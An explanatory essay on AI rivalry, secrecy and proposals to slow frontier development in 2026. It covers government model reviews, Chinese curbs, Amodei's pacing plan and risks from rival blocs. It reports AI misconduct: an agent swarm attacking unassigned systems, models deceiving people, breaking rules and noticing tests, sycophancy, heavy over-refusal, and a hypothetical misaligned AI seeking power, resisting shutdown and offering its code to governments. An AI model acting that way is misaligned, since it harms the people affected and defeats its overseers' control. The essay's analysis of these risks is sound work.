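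OpenAI began the limited preview on 26 June and told the government which customers were taking part. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company objected to making this the normal procedure, arguing that it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending against cyberattacks. Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*). OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington for more government tests, then announced on 7 July that everyone could have the model two days later.

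Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission to release a model. A White House official denied it, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model. The June executive order requires no licence, but it tells national security agencies to develop classified methods for judging which models are dangerous enough to deserve closer attention, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*. Because the methods are classified, outsiders cannot check whether the government treats all companies alike, which is a serious problem when one of those companies is suing the government.

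The official denial became harder to believe in December. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally delays their release. He wrote that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, and he compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. He named neither the models nor his sources for these claims. If he is right, the government has a power over AI releases that it publicly denies having, and neither Congress nor voters can easily judge how well it uses that power.

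Fear of foreign misuse played a part in both interventions. But competition with China was also a reason to end them quickly, because customers abroad could try Chinese models while Fable 5 was offline and GPT-5.6 was restricted.

### What China guards

Chinese developers publish many of their models' weights, mostly for their own reasons, so Beijing has concentrated on keeping people and companies in China. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reports that in 2025 the authorities advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and that by May 2026 some staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before any foreign trip. China had long applied this rule to nuclear scientists and the heads of state-owned companies. In September the government extended it to the spouses and children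 of some executives, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and the industry ministry did not respond to questions.

The restrictions could backfire because they give ambitious young engineers a reason to leave China before becoming important enough to need permission. The restrictions also reduce informal contact between researchers in the two countries, which is one of the easier ways for each side to learn that the other is less advanced, or less hostile, than it feared.

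Beijing has also reversed an American company's purchase of an AI startup founded in China. Manus, which makes AI agents, closed its Chinese offices in July 2025 and moved to Singapore. Meta bought it that December for more than $2 billion. China's commerce ministry announced an investigation within days of the deal closing, and the authorities later barred Manus's two founders from leaving China. Reuters' *China orders Meta to unwind $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* reported that in April 2026 China's planning agency ordered the parties to undo the deal. By then, Manus staff had already moved into Meta's offices. *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) reports that Manus announced in August that it was becoming independent again and warned that some users might lose their data.

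In July China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including open ones. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* points out that such limits could work only for future releases, since nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

Draft Chinese export controls followed in October. They cover 23 AI-related technologies, and their thresholds for large models include training that uses 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, a size of two trillion parameters, and a global top-ten place on relevant rankings. Shivam (2026) explains in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the restrictions would not cover access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. A German company could keep using a leading Chinese model over the internet, but might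 no longer be able to download it. The American letter of June instead stopped foreigners from using a model whose weights Anthropic had never released.

The public consultation on the draft ran until 15 November. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is not closing its open models yet but is making clear that it can. This fits Xi's July speech in Shanghai. Many people noticed his call to encourage open source, but Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, finds an equally important demand in the speech that AI remain secure and controllable. The Chinese government has not had to choose between openness and control while its companies were behind, but a Chinese model good enough to alarm Beijing would force it to choose.

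### The secret about encryption

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. Before the announcement, the companies told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms, publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

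The statement did include what the public needed to respond. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics, and the companies urged everyone to switch to them. They also moved up the switch for their own systems, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

In computer security, people who find a flaw normally tell those who can fix it before making it public. Usually they tell the software's maker, which can often issue a repair within weeks, but replacing encryption across the internet takes years. In the meantime, two American companies and the American government know about weaknesses that most other countries can only guess at, and the NSA's job includes reading foreign communications. Britain knew enough to reassure its own public. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of its National Cyber Security Centre,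 confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Governments such as Brazil's and China's have to take the Americans' word that there is no immediate threat.

Reports differ on what the NSA asked the companies to do. VandeHei writes that the administration asked them to pause this work, partly because officials feared that China would steal it, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, a summary of German and British reports, says the agency asked them to confine the research to small, defined teams working closely with it. The joint statement argues against stopping, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Yet the companies are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new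 attacks on widely used encryption. If those safeguards work, outside cryptographers will get less help from the best models than the companies' own teams do.

The case illustrates Apollo's warning. VandeHei dates the private conversations with the administration to the summer, so for months unreleased models had an ability with consequences for everyone who uses the internet, and hardly anyone knew. The companies told a government, though, as Apollo had recommended, and the government eventually warned the public. The case also supports keeping methods secret, since publishing them would have armed attackers years before most systems were ready.

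The reasons for withholding the dates of discovery are weaker. An attacker would gain little from knowing whether the first discovery came in June or October, though a rival might learn how quickly American models are improving. The public would also learn how long the companies and the government had waited. The announcement itself already revealed something valuable to Chinese researchers, who now know there is a weakness to find.

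### What pushes the other way?

Competition sometimes makes companies more open, at least about access. Anthropic had planned to take Fable 5 out of its monthly subscriptions and charge for each use, because it was short of computing capacity. In July it decided to keep the model in its more expensive plans. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes the decision to competition from GPT-5.6 and perhaps, to a lesser extent, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi. A company cannot easily withhold a model when customers can get something nearly as good elsewhere. Wider access lets people see what a finished model does, but they still cannot see how the company built it or what it is using internally.

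The need to recruit researchers discourages AI companies from keeping their methods secret, and it is one of Liang Wenfeng's reasons for publishing DeepSeek's work. Laboratories that publish little have to attract good researchers in other ways, such as higher pay or more computing power. That is easier for OpenAI than for a university or a small start-up, so secrecy may help concentrate talent in the richest companies.

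Laws can require openness that competition would not produce. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents to the state. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models, a subject Apollo thought the public knew too little about. These summaries go to officials rather than the public, and companies may remove trade secrets from what they publish, so most methods remain hidden.

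In August the White House told developers that open-weight models would be exempt from its voluntary testing programme. The exemption may encourage companies to publish their weights to avoid government tests. But a company that finds a fault after publishing the weights cannot withdraw the model the way Anthropic withdrew Fable 5.

Safety findings are the easiest of the four to share, because they seldom help a competitor build a better model. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results, some of them embarrassing. Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than Anthropic's own models. OpenAI found that Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the time in tests designed to catch false statements. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* describes the exchange.

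Safety findings can also stay hidden for reasons other than foreign rivalry. In October 2024, about 40 researchers took part in an American government exercise and found 139 new ways around the safeguards of several AI systems. The government never published the report. People familiar with it blamed domestic politics, including a wish to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*.

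By the summer of 2026, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all wanted outsiders to test frontier models before public release, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* noted. Such tests would show what a model can do without revealing how it was built, which should suit companies that fear being copied. But if testing starts 30 days before release, the company may already have been using the model for months to build the next one.

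## Can a company slow down while its rivals keep going?

A company that delays a model's release but uses the model to build the next one has not slowed down much. Slowing the research itself is riskier, because a developer that does so alone may fall behind. OpenAI and Anthropic had both allowed for that risk in their safety policies before Amodei called on the industry to slow down.

### What if a rival has no safeguards?

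An AI company's safety policy lists the dangerous abilities the company tests its models for and the precautions it will take if it finds them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model with "High" capability, such as one that could help a novice make a known biological weapon, needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

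A section headed "Marginal risk" deals with competitors. If another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires for that kind of danger. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and it may then make the change only if:

- it judges that "doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm";
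- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to back this up.

The reasoning behind the clause is that safeguards on one model achieve little if an attacker can get the same help from another. But OpenAI decides for itself whether the overall risk has grown. It included the last condition to avoid a race to the bottom, but safeguards could still fall close to the level of a careless rival. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and the rival at 2. The clause could let OpenAI drop to 3, and if every other company had the same clause, they could all end up at about 3. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause as soon as it came out.

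Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to be stricter. The company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as keeping what had worked and making the company's decisions more transparent. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi thought the main change was that Anthropic no longer promised to hold back a potentially unsafe model if someone else had released one first.

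The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. In it, Anthropic says that if one company paused while others carried on with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of its industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

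An appendix contains three promises that depend on competitors. Two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or that double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic must know first | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
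| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their precautions, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a better precaution | Strong evidence that the precaution greatly reduces risk and that Anthropic could adopt it at no greater cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

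None of these promises covers a close race against a careless rival, the situation that worries people who make the race argument. In that case Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider pausing". The evidence Anthropic requires is also hard to get, because competitors hide their unreleased models and the condition about careful competitors would include any Chinese laboratory about to reach the same level.

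### From Davos to the employees' letter

At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei both favoured slowing down if their competitors did too, though Amodei doubted that anyone could enforce an agreement to do so.

In *When AI Builds Itself*, a report published on 4 June, Anthropic warned that AI might be able to design and train its own successors within two years. It asked the world's main laboratories to slow down or temporarily pause frontier research, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). Anthropic offered to slow down only if every rival did the same, much the same condition as at Davos.

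Later that summer, more than 1,100 AI workers signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. Leading scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic signed the letter, and both companies endorsed it, according to headlines collected by The AI Daily Brief. The signatories were asking for a way to slow down if necessary, which is easier for a company to endorse than actually slowing down.

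The letter called for an international effort, but America could also begin alone. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be better, although the group's earlier plan put an international agreement first. It defines pacing as controlling when AI above a given capability level is developed within a jurisdiction, which a single country can do.

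### Amodei's September plan

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. His two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's swarm of agents had attacked systems nobody had told it to attack. He thought a more capable swarm could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within a year.

Amodei also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute called for one. Models at the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any serious way, so he thought researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can study, and he believes even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

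According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, companies would use the time gained by slowing down for alignment, testing, interpretability (looking inside a model to work out how it reaches its answers) and running their operations more carefully. These are good uses of a delay. But waiting until 2026 made slowing down more expensive, because the leading companies had much more money at stake by then.

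Amodei's plan has three steps, ending with coordination with authoritarian governments. The first step is embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. They would check that the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess both how it trained its models and the finished products. Amodei took the idea from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic committed to this step at once, without waiting for anyone else.

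Embedded evaluators matter to rivals as well as to the public. If Google promised to keep a new model out of its research for a month, OpenAI could not tell whether it had kept the promise. An evaluator inside Google could confirm this without revealing Google's methods. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that kind of information lets both firms stop.

Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support.

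### Support from rivals, refusal from governments

Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed the proposal soon after it appeared, and Altman said OpenAI would also let in independent evaluators. President Trump refused to support a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Altman replied that the president could win the Nobel Peace Prize. The newsletter writer Alberto describes both exchanges in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

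Beijing dismissed the essay as coming from a "Cold War playbook". According to Alberto, Global Times called it an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" and to exclude China from governing AI.

After Trump's refusal, the companies were still free to slow down separately, but they had no official support for doing it together. The administration was less hostile to letting evaluators in. Amodei notes that a document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps for the whole industry.

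### The November delay

While Amodei was calling for a slower pace, his company was speeding up. On 5 November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Anthropic had given METR internal data and let it interview staff. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

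Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had reached the threshold in its own policy for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what its current models could do. Using forecasts makes sense, because by the time test scores show that progress has accelerated, the research that caused the acceleration is already over. But Anthropic did not reveal how much acceleration it expected or from which models.

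Under the policy, crossing the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop, but it does commit the company to measures such as ambitious security research, thorough checks of its models' alignment, and logging all critical development work so that AI can search the logs for threats from human staff or AI.

Amodei announced something closer to a slowdown in a second essay on 30 November. Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of building a model, in which it learns from a huge amount of data. Amodei said the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse.

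The company also moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, with more than 100 to follow, including some who had led work on capabilities. It found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

The other new measure concerned self-improvement. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make future models more capable, though it may use the model for safety work immediately. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Amodei called the wait an experiment. He wants Congress to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days and to let a qualified agency extend that period.

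He compared the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running away. According to Freedom Bunker, he thought full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement, would be "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". He thought AI could not yet do it but might soon.

While a company waits to use a new model, it can keep using its previous one, so it loses only the extra speed the new one would have added. If the new model makes research 20% faster, the company loses about two days of progress in a 14-day wait and 15 days in a 90-day wait. If the new model doubles the speed of research, it loses seven days and 45 days. A rule requiring such a wait would therefore slow companies most when AI was doing the most to speed up AI research.

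Amodei's proposed law has four other parts:

- Companies would assess risks, and report serious incidents, when they begin training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as when they release it.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or an internal use that was too dangerous.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
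- Regulators would block models above certain levels of capability unless safety had improved to match.

Amodei prefers the last of these to a cap on computing power, but he did not propose any levels and would leave that to a qualified agency such as CAISI, the government's testing centre. Deciding how much safety is enough for a given level of capability is probably the hardest part of pacing, and nobody has done it yet.

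### What have the other companies done?

The leaders of all four companies in the table have publicly supported pacing, but their companies' actions on it vary widely.

| Company | Position | Known steps by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei proposed the plan | Embedded evaluators; pretraining delayed by at least six weeks; a 14-day wait; new general releases on hold |
| OpenAI | Altman supported it | Embedded evaluators |
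| Google DeepMind | Hassabis supported it | No known delay; four Gemini 4 models released between mid-October and 18 November |
| xAI | Musk supported it | None known |

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have fully kept its promise about evaluators. thezvi, who praised both commitments, reports that the companies are letting evaluators in but giving them less access than employees have, to protect intellectual property. Rivalry is therefore limiting a measure meant to make that rivalry less dangerous.

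Google's releases do not prove that its research has continued at full speed. Anthropic also released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, after deciding to delay its next training run. Google's Logan Kilpatrick made a more revealing remark in September, when he said that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". By Amodei's reasoning, a company that sees those signs should slow down, but Google has not announced that it will.

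Amodei believes companies copy each other's good practices even when no law requires it, and he calls this a "race to the top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this method works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

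Events in autumn 2026 give this idea some support. OpenAI quickly copied the evaluators, but no competitor is known to have copied the training delay in the week after Amodei announced it, or in the month after Anthropic first disclosed it to investors. Using evaluators means spending some money and giving up some privacy, while a company that delays training could lose customers and its place in the race. The race to the top may therefore work well for precautions that require small sacrifices, but badly for slowing down.

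### Is it a sales pitch?

Fudan University's centre noted that Anthropic's June call for a pause came days after the company had reportedly filed confidential papers for a share sale that could value it at almost $1 trillion. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes a more detailed case about events in November. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, and Amodei published his second essay 11 days later. The company had already disclosed the delay in its prospectus of 26 October as one of the risks to investors. After its shares began trading, it presented the same delay to the public as leadership on safety.

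Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the second essay, according to Reuters figures relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. An index provider was adding Anthropic to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise does not show that investors were rewarding the delay. But it does suggest that they did not regard six weeks as a serious loss.

Anthropic benefits from a reputation for caution, but its prospectus is evidence that the delay was real. Even Tech Trenches believes Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus could bring legal penalties. The company also warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue, which is an unusual disclosure in a document meant to sell shares. The danger Amodei describes does not depend on his motives, and METR found independently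 that Anthropic's development was accelerating.

A better complaint is that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay. Only the company knew that pretraining was due to start in November and will decide when it is ready to start. Evaluators with full access could confirm both dates.

### Can companies be trusted to police themselves?

Amodei says a company cannot slow down while its rivals keep going. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He wants a law because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger everyone. He describes Anthropic's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

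The dispute over Anthropic's August risk report shows why outside checks matter. The company wrote that its AI progress had accelerated by "less than a factor of 2", which kept it below the threshold in its policy. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated that Anthropic's private figures implied a factor of 1.97 and thought the public version understated the acceleration. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. With figures this close, the result could depend on how the company chose to measure.

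Anthropic had also removed so much from the public version that other people could not easily check METR's work. McCandlish accepted this but argued that revealing exactly what was speeding up the research could help others go faster. He may well be right, since few things would be more useful to a competitor. But the public therefore has to rely on the evaluators' judgement.

The 14-day wait has a similar weakness, because Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and which research counts as safety work. A project to make a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, could make it both safer and more useful, and the company would choose how to classify it.

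Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, distrusts the proposed law more than he distrusts the companies. According to Freedom Bunker, he objects that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI but none on aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it. He also expects large companies with plenty of lawyers to write the rules and keep newcomers out.

Amodei would apply the law only to frontier companies, so a firm like Argil would be exempt unless it began building frontier models. This partly answers the worry about newcomers, though a start-up that reached the frontier would face rules written with established companies in mind. The worry about officials is harder to dismiss. In 2026 the same government barred Anthropic from defence work after the company refused to drop two restrictions, and reportedly delayed several companies' models in secret. A law with published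 criteria and a right of appeal would be better, but it would still give the government a great deal of power.

### Would slowing together be legal?

Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, because customers then get less and pay more. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic privately agreed that none of them would release a better model before June, they could be breaking the law even if their only motive was safety. Amodei was probably thinking partly of this when he called some kinds of coordination legally challenging.

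A company can legally slow down on its own, as Anthropic has done. If Congress required the same waiting period of every company, they would not need a private agreement. Antitrust law therefore gives companies a good reason to ask for legislation, but it is a poor excuse for doing nothing in the meantime. Companies are still in a difficult position while the president opposes a slowdown, because antitrust law bars them from agreeing among themselves to slow down and they cannot expect the government to bring them together.

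### A gift to China, or a way to contain it?

Some American critics think the plan helps China. Freedom Bunker said sarcastically that it was sure China would adopt a speed limit too. Beijing sees the plan as an attempt to hold China back.

Each side objects to a different half of Amodei's proposal. He wants American companies to slow down, and he wants to restrict China's access to chips and foreign data centres so that it cannot use the time to catch up. The restrictions are his reply to the American critics. If every American company copied Anthropic's six-week delay, they would use up at most about a fifth of a seven-month lead, and better export controls could recover some of that time. thezvi, otherwise a severe critic of Amodei, agrees that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

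That reply also partly justifies Beijing's complaint. Amodei has said openly that he wants democracies to stay ahead, and a Chinese official has no obvious reason to welcome a safety plan that includes weakening Chinese companies. But Global Times described only this part of the plan. The waiting period, the evaluators and the power to block dangerous models would apply to American companies, and none requires China to act.

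### Is it too little to matter?

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. Casar replied to the second essay that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) also reports that AI safety experts thought Amodei's proposal would fail to stop the most dangerous advances.

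Anthropic's own figures give this objection some weight. Suppose the company now makes twice as much progress in a week as it did a year ago, and a six-week delay stopped all of its progress. In the remaining 46 weeks of the year, it would still make as much progress as it once made in 92. Its average speed over the year would be about 1.8 times the old rate instead of twice. The real effect is smaller, because the delay affects pretraining while the company's other research continues.

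Amodei replies that stopping would be "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that it is possible to build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi points out that Amodei does not explain how the company would find out it was wrong, and asks him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined it.

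Asking Amodei whether he would accept a pause that included China would separate two positions he tends to combine. If he would accept one, rivalry is his main reason for continuing. If he would refuse even then, for example because AI could cure diseases, his case depends less on China than it seems to. At Davos he favoured a slower pace and doubted only that anyone could enforce an agreement, which fits the first position. By November he was calling a pause undesirable as well as infeasible, which is closer to the second, unless he meant only a pause without China.

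As an American law, the ban would not bind Chinese companies, but its supporters can fairly answer that Amodei's waiting period would not bind those companies either. They disagree with him mainly about how dangerous superintelligence is and how much of the American lead is worth giving up to avoid it.

### Did rivalry make slowing impossible?

In January Amodei called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". By November 2026 his company had slowed down a little, without a law, an agreement or a promise from anyone else. According to Tech Trenches, he wrote in October that Anthropic had already held Mythos back from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic was still among the leading companies afterwards, and it had a successful share sale.

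Competition had not eased during the year, but Amodei's view of the danger had changed. This suggests that "impossible" had really meant that slowing down wasn't worth what the company would lose. A company at or near the front can evidently lose some weeks, or even a few months, and still compete. One that was struggling to keep up might not be able to, and it would have more reason to take risks.

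Rivalry has had a clearer effect on what companies will promise. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor has none, and Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause with promises that depend on how its competitors behave. Both companies can still choose to be careful, but they are unwilling to commit to it before they know what their competitors will do.

Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next, but it waits only 14 days itself. Acting alone, it will accept about a sixth to a quarter of the delay it considers right for the industry. The difference gives a rough idea of how much rivalry shortens the wait it will accept, though some of it may be due to caution about an untested rule.

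Anthropic plans to publish a broader policy on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The postponed training run is due to start the same month, unless the company decides it needs more time. A new Congress will also have begun work by then. Calls in Congress for restrictions on AI are growing, but a bill to slow every company down would normally need the signature of the president, who has already rejected the idea.

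## What dangers arise when rival blocs build advanced AI separately?

Even if every American company slowed down, a laboratory in China could lose control of its AI, and Americans would suffer along with everyone else. Chinese citizens face the same danger from American laboratories. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which Matthew Rendall wrote with Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, describes three dangers for a country that races to build AI: its rival may overtake it, the race may lead to war, and people may lose control of AI. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races, but loss of control is new and would hurt the leader as much as the follower.

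### When one project loses control

A misaligned superintelligence would be unlikely to stay in the country that built it, so every country faces the combined risk from all the projects. Suppose two blocs each run one project with a 10% chance of losing control of its AI. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one project fails is 19%. With five such projects, it is 41%. But if the projects all train AI in the same flawed way, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and the combined risk will be closer to 10%.

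Separate projects also find it harder to learn from each other's mistakes. If one bloc has a near miss and explains it to the other, whose risk then falls to 5%, the combined risk is 14.5% instead of 19%. OpenAI published a technical report on its agents' attack on Hugging Face, so Chinese developers could learn from that case. But that attack was hard to keep quiet because it had an outside victim, and a near miss on a company's own servers is easier to hide.

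Rendall and colleagues explain that training rewards an AI system for what it does, while its reasons stay mostly hidden. Many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training and different behaviour later, and the best models can often tell when someone is testing them. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power and resources, so a system with the wrong goals would have reason to seek both and to stop people from switching it off. Rivalry between states could help such a system. Lukas Gloor, whom the paper cites, suggests that it could send its source code and engineering instructions to governments with little to lose, promising to help them dominate the world. A government that thought it was losing the race might accept the offer.

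Racing adds to the danger because safe AGI takes longer to build than unsafe AGI, and because the least cautious developer can decide for everyone. If nine laboratories reject a method as too dangerous but a tenth tries it, the restraint of the other nine may not prevent harm.

Evidence supports some of this, since current models do deceive people and break rules. The claim that a superintelligence would do so on a scale that threatens humanity is an inference from these cases and from general arguments about goals. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that the existential risk is large or that there is none.

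The evidence that competition shortens safety work is more direct. Miles Brundage, a former policy lead at OpenAI, presents it in an essay in the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). By 2025, companies gave outside testers a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for many months. Testing had also become more efficient, but companies kept releasing models with faults they could have found. OpenAI, for example, withdrew a version of GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. These cases are evidence of what racing does to safety work, but the race was among American companies, so they are not evidence that rivalry with China is the cause.

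Defenders of racing reply that nobody can learn to control advanced AI without building it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, summarize the argument: results from weak models may not apply to strong ones, and strong models can do alignment research. Aschenbrenner adds that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to work on safety when the danger is greatest. Anthropic's six-week delay is a small example of a leading company doing this. Rendall and colleagues object that the plan depends on a government wanting to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does.

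They think each bloc should at least share what it learns about alignment, because no state gains when a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect because those devices did not make the weapons more powerful, while a method that makes AI follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to an army.

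### Why might a losing state attack?

If AGI could give its owner a permanent advantage, a state that expects a rival to build it first has a reason to attack before then. States have fought preventive wars for similar reasons, and the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

Rendall and colleagues describe several ways an AI race could make war more likely. Military AI leaves people less time to think in a crisis, and a weaker state might let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. AI is also harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win. And if AI seemed to be rapidly improving itself, each side might fear that the balance of power was about to shift permanently.

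They also give reasons for doubt. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. That complacency makes war less likely but a loss of control more likely. If leaders start to take superintelligence seriously, as safety campaigners want, they will have stronger reasons both to cooperate and to attack.

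### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) tries to turn this danger into a form of deterrence. All three authors have ties to the industry. Eric Schmidt is the former Google chief executive who opposed the 2023 pause. Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, and left three months later to lead Meta's work on superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind the 2023 statement on extinction, and has advised xAI.

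They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that sees a rival making a bid for dominance through AI would sabotage the project before it succeeded. If each side expects this, neither should try. David Abecassis lists the possible attacks in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, a critique written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. They become more severe in steps:

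1. covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run;
2. open cyberattacks;
3. physical attacks on data centres;
4. wider hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI.

Starting with the mildest attack gives the rival a chance to back down. Under the proposal, governments would also discuss their red lines, let each other see more of what happens in their data centres, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

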